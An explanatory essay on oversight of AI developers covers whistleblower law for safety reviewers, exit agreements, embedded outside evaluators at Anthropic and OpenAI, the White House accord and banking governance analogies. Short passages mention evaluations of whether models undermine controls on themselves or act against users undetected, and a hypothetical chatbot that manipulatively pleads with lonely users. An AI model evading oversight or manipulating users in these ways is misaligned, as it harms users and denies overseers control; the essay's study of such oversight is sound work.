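The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it gives little protection to safety staff in California or London. The EU's AI Office opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025, and a tester in San Francisco can use it. But SB 53 does not protect her if she reports to a European regulator, so her employer might be able to dismiss her for it.

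The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend protection to employees and contractors across the United States who report a breach of federal law or a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. A worker who won her case could get her job back with double her lost pay, and a company could not use an employment contract to force the dispute into private arbitration. The bill was still not law in early December 2026, and Grassley will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January.

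### Two reviewers who lose their jobs

Suppose Dana and Omar both review models for a large developer in San Francisco. Dana objects to a companion chatbot for adults that pleads with lonely users whenever they try to end a conversation. She has evidence that some users are losing sleep and neglecting their friends, but no California or federal law forbids the feature. Omar, who tests for weapons risks, finds that a new model gives expert-level help with making a nerve agent, and that a manager has deleted this result from the safety report the company is about to publish. Each writes to the vice-president they work under, and the company dismisses both.

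Omar has a strong claim under SB 53 because testing for this danger is his job, a nerve agent could easily kill more than 50 people, and he told someone with authority over him. SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an ordinary engineer who reported the deleted result could rely on the general whistleblower law.

Dana has no claim under either law, however good her evidence is, because the harm is spread over thousands of conversations and the feature is legal. She would have a better chance in Dublin, because the AI Act bans manipulative techniques that lead people into seriously harmful decisions. If she reasonably believed that the pleading broke this ban, the directive would protect her even if a regulator later disagreed.

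How reviewers object also matters. If Dana had reasonable grounds to write that the feature deceives consumers in breach of state law, the general law might cover her. Reviewers therefore have a reason to put their objections in legal terms, which many ethics staff already do because managers listen to lawyers. Omar would lose his protection under SB 53 if he took the result to a friend at an outside safety group, even to ask whether he had understood it. Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 say the company dismissed them for contact with such groups.

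Most known objections from reviewers are closer to Dana's than to Omar's. They concerned biased software, copied artworks, dangerous advice and sexual chatbots. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026, but her reported worry about keeping erotica from teenagers did not concern catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

### Exit agreements and what replaced them

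A contract can silence a reviewer even where the law would let her speak. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused risked losing the equity they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

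Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take vested equity back. The company may never have used that power, but the threat was enough to keep people quiet. It also hid the extent of the problem, because outsiders couldn't tell whether a former reviewer was silent because of an agreement or because they had no concerns to raise.

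Later that month, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity and removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from their earlier promises not to criticize the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them. In July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from going to regulators. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to do so.

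Anthropic had used milder terms. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote in July 2024 that the company had routinely put non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements but had never tied them to vested equity. He said the company was removing the clauses and would not enforce existing ones against anyone who raised safety concerns.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to drop such clauses and to create an anonymous channel to their boards, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after the other channels had failed. SB 53 grants part of this by requiring an internal channel and forbidding contracts that stop safety staff from making the reports it protects, but it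 does not protect people who go public.

In its *Raising Concerns Policy*, OpenAI encourages employees to speak up about serious risks to society and promises not to tolerate retaliation against those who do so in good faith. But OpenAI also decides whether a concern was raised in good faith and whether a later dismissal was retaliation, so the policy protects a reviewer least when the company wants to dismiss her.

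Ordinary confidentiality agreements still limit what former employees can disclose. They can call OpenAI's culture broken, as David Robinson did, but they may break their contracts if they publish the test results that would prove it. These agreements have good reasons behind them, since the results may contain trade secrets or help someone build a weapon. One solution is to let outside auditors examine the evidence under the same confidentiality terms and publish their conclusions.

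### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment staff. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the terms. The team can observe how Anthropic trains its models. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and information about its models' architecture, though it can approve sharing architectural details that matter for assessing a risk. It encourages staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risk.

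Anthropic can require METR to redact information in agreed categories and decides what falls into them, but it cannot veto what METR publishes. METR may tell readers how much access it had and whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less information and fewer rights to publish.

The new terms improve on those for earlier work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it. Anthropic did neither, although the review was critical. The METR researchers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

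METR's next report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

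Whether METR deserves that trust is disputed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published a month before Anthropic announced the terms, argued that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges compared this with the stricter rules for accountants, who normally could not audit people they had lived with or dated. The October review is some evidence that METR's staff can criticise Anthropic despite these ties.

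Gyges' other objection, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, is harder to answer. No law requires the company to let METR in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says outsiders should understand its systems nearly as well as the company does, and it compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators station inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot send its examiners away, and a regulator can order the bank to change its behaviour. METR can only publish its findings and cannot stop a launch.

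Even bank examiners can come under pressure. Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said the New York Fed fired her in 2012 because she would not change a critical finding about Goldman. The New York Fed denied it, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public funding would reduce one conflict of interest, because Anthropic currently directly pays Accenture, a consulting company that also evaluates its models.

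### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would also get "employee-like access" at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a separate task. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's task looked a lot like contract work.

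Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December checking OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the limits of the arrangement. OpenAI approves the participating staff, decides on each request for more access, and can request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment other than computing power, equipment and desks.

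Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the team's aim as finding out whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

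OpenAI's rules on who may talk to Apollo's assessors make them less useful to an internal reviewer with a complaint. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. If a reviewer who wasn't approved wanted to report that her manager had buried a result, OpenAI would hear about the contact before she could make her report.

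Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that conversations with staff help outsiders find their blind spots. She also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

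OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, and it controls whether the work continues after the pilots. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot. Apollo warned that it might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models could act against users or whether the safeguards would catch it if they did. An assessor's right to explain the limits of its work is useful here because the public learned of the problem while it could still be fixed.

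None of the four can stop a launch. But Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop one. Transluce may also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. This may be the most valuable part of the agreement, because the committee otherwise hears mainly from management. It would help more if the committee had to receive the findings before a release, but Transluce's six weeks are not tied to a release.

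### The promises to the White House

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI promised President Trump in September 2026 that they would use outside auditors, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Their agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the accord's four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

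On 3 December the White House gave the companies until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Under the same timetable, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start before anyone has settled what they should audit against.

Each company hires its own auditor. It is not publicly known who will be able to redact or delay the auditors' reports, or whether the public will see them. Nobody has announced that the auditors will be able to stop a launch. A company that ended its auditor's work early would break a promise to the president but no law. The president could cause the company trouble, so the promise has some force, but only while he cares about it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,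 summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The promised safety teams may matter less than they seem to, because most of these companies already have one. A new team changes little unless releases require its approval or it can report directly to the board.

### The chief risk officer of a bank

Banks have more experience than AI developers of employing people to object to profitable plans. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators strengthened the position of the chief risk officer, the executive who oversees a bank's risks. In *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, recommended that this officer have direct access to the board and no responsibility for any part of the business that makes money. It also recommended that the board or its risk committee approve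 the officer's appointment and dismissal, and that the bank publicly disclose the officer's departure and discuss the reasons with its regulator.

The banking model would not allow the arrangements at OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's head of safety reports to an executive who also runs research, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has also been its chief science officer. Under the banking model, an executive who wanted to remove a head of safety would first have to persuade the directors, who could ask the head of safety for her account.

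Some evidence suggests that reporting lines matter. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board lost less value in the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. Cautious banks may have been more likely to choose that arrangement, so the reporting line need not be the cause. The study also measured returns to shareholders, and an AI release can harm the public without costing shareholders anything.

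A company must keep the post of chief risk officer filled, and the officer needs directors who will stand up to management. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022 and collapsed in March 2023. OpenAI's directors fired the company's chief executive in November 2023 but agreed to reinstate him within days.

The comparison with banks has other weaknesses. A bank can set a limit in dollars and see when a trader exceeds it, while two competent testers may disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Banks also have regulators who can punish them for ignoring their risk officers. Protecting one officer from the chief executive doesn't protect that officer's staff unless they can reach the board too.

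### An internal audit function

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes another way to inform directors. Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work and report directly to the board. In the usual scheme, the people who build a product are the first line of defence, the reviewers are the second, and the auditors, who examine the work of both, are the third.

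An auditor would examine past launches rather than decide whether a chatbot was ready. She might pick ten recent ones and check whether reviewers had enough time, whether managers kept their promises to fix faults, and whether executives saw the reviewers' own conclusions. At Google, she could have compared the two versions of the Bard review. At OpenAI, she could have told the directors, before the next model arrived, that GPT-4o's testers had about a week. Schuett also suggests that internal auditors could receive whistleblowers' reports, which would suit someone like Dana, whose complaint is serious but doesn't involve a crime.

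Schuett acknowledges that audits slow a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefit depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice. Such auditors are especially hard to find in AI, because few people understand the tests for dangerous abilities, and most of them would rather run the tests than check the paperwork. An audit of past launches also comes too late to protect anyone those launches harmed. The auditors would still be employees, but if the board controlled their pay and dismissal, they would not depend on the executives whose launches they examined.
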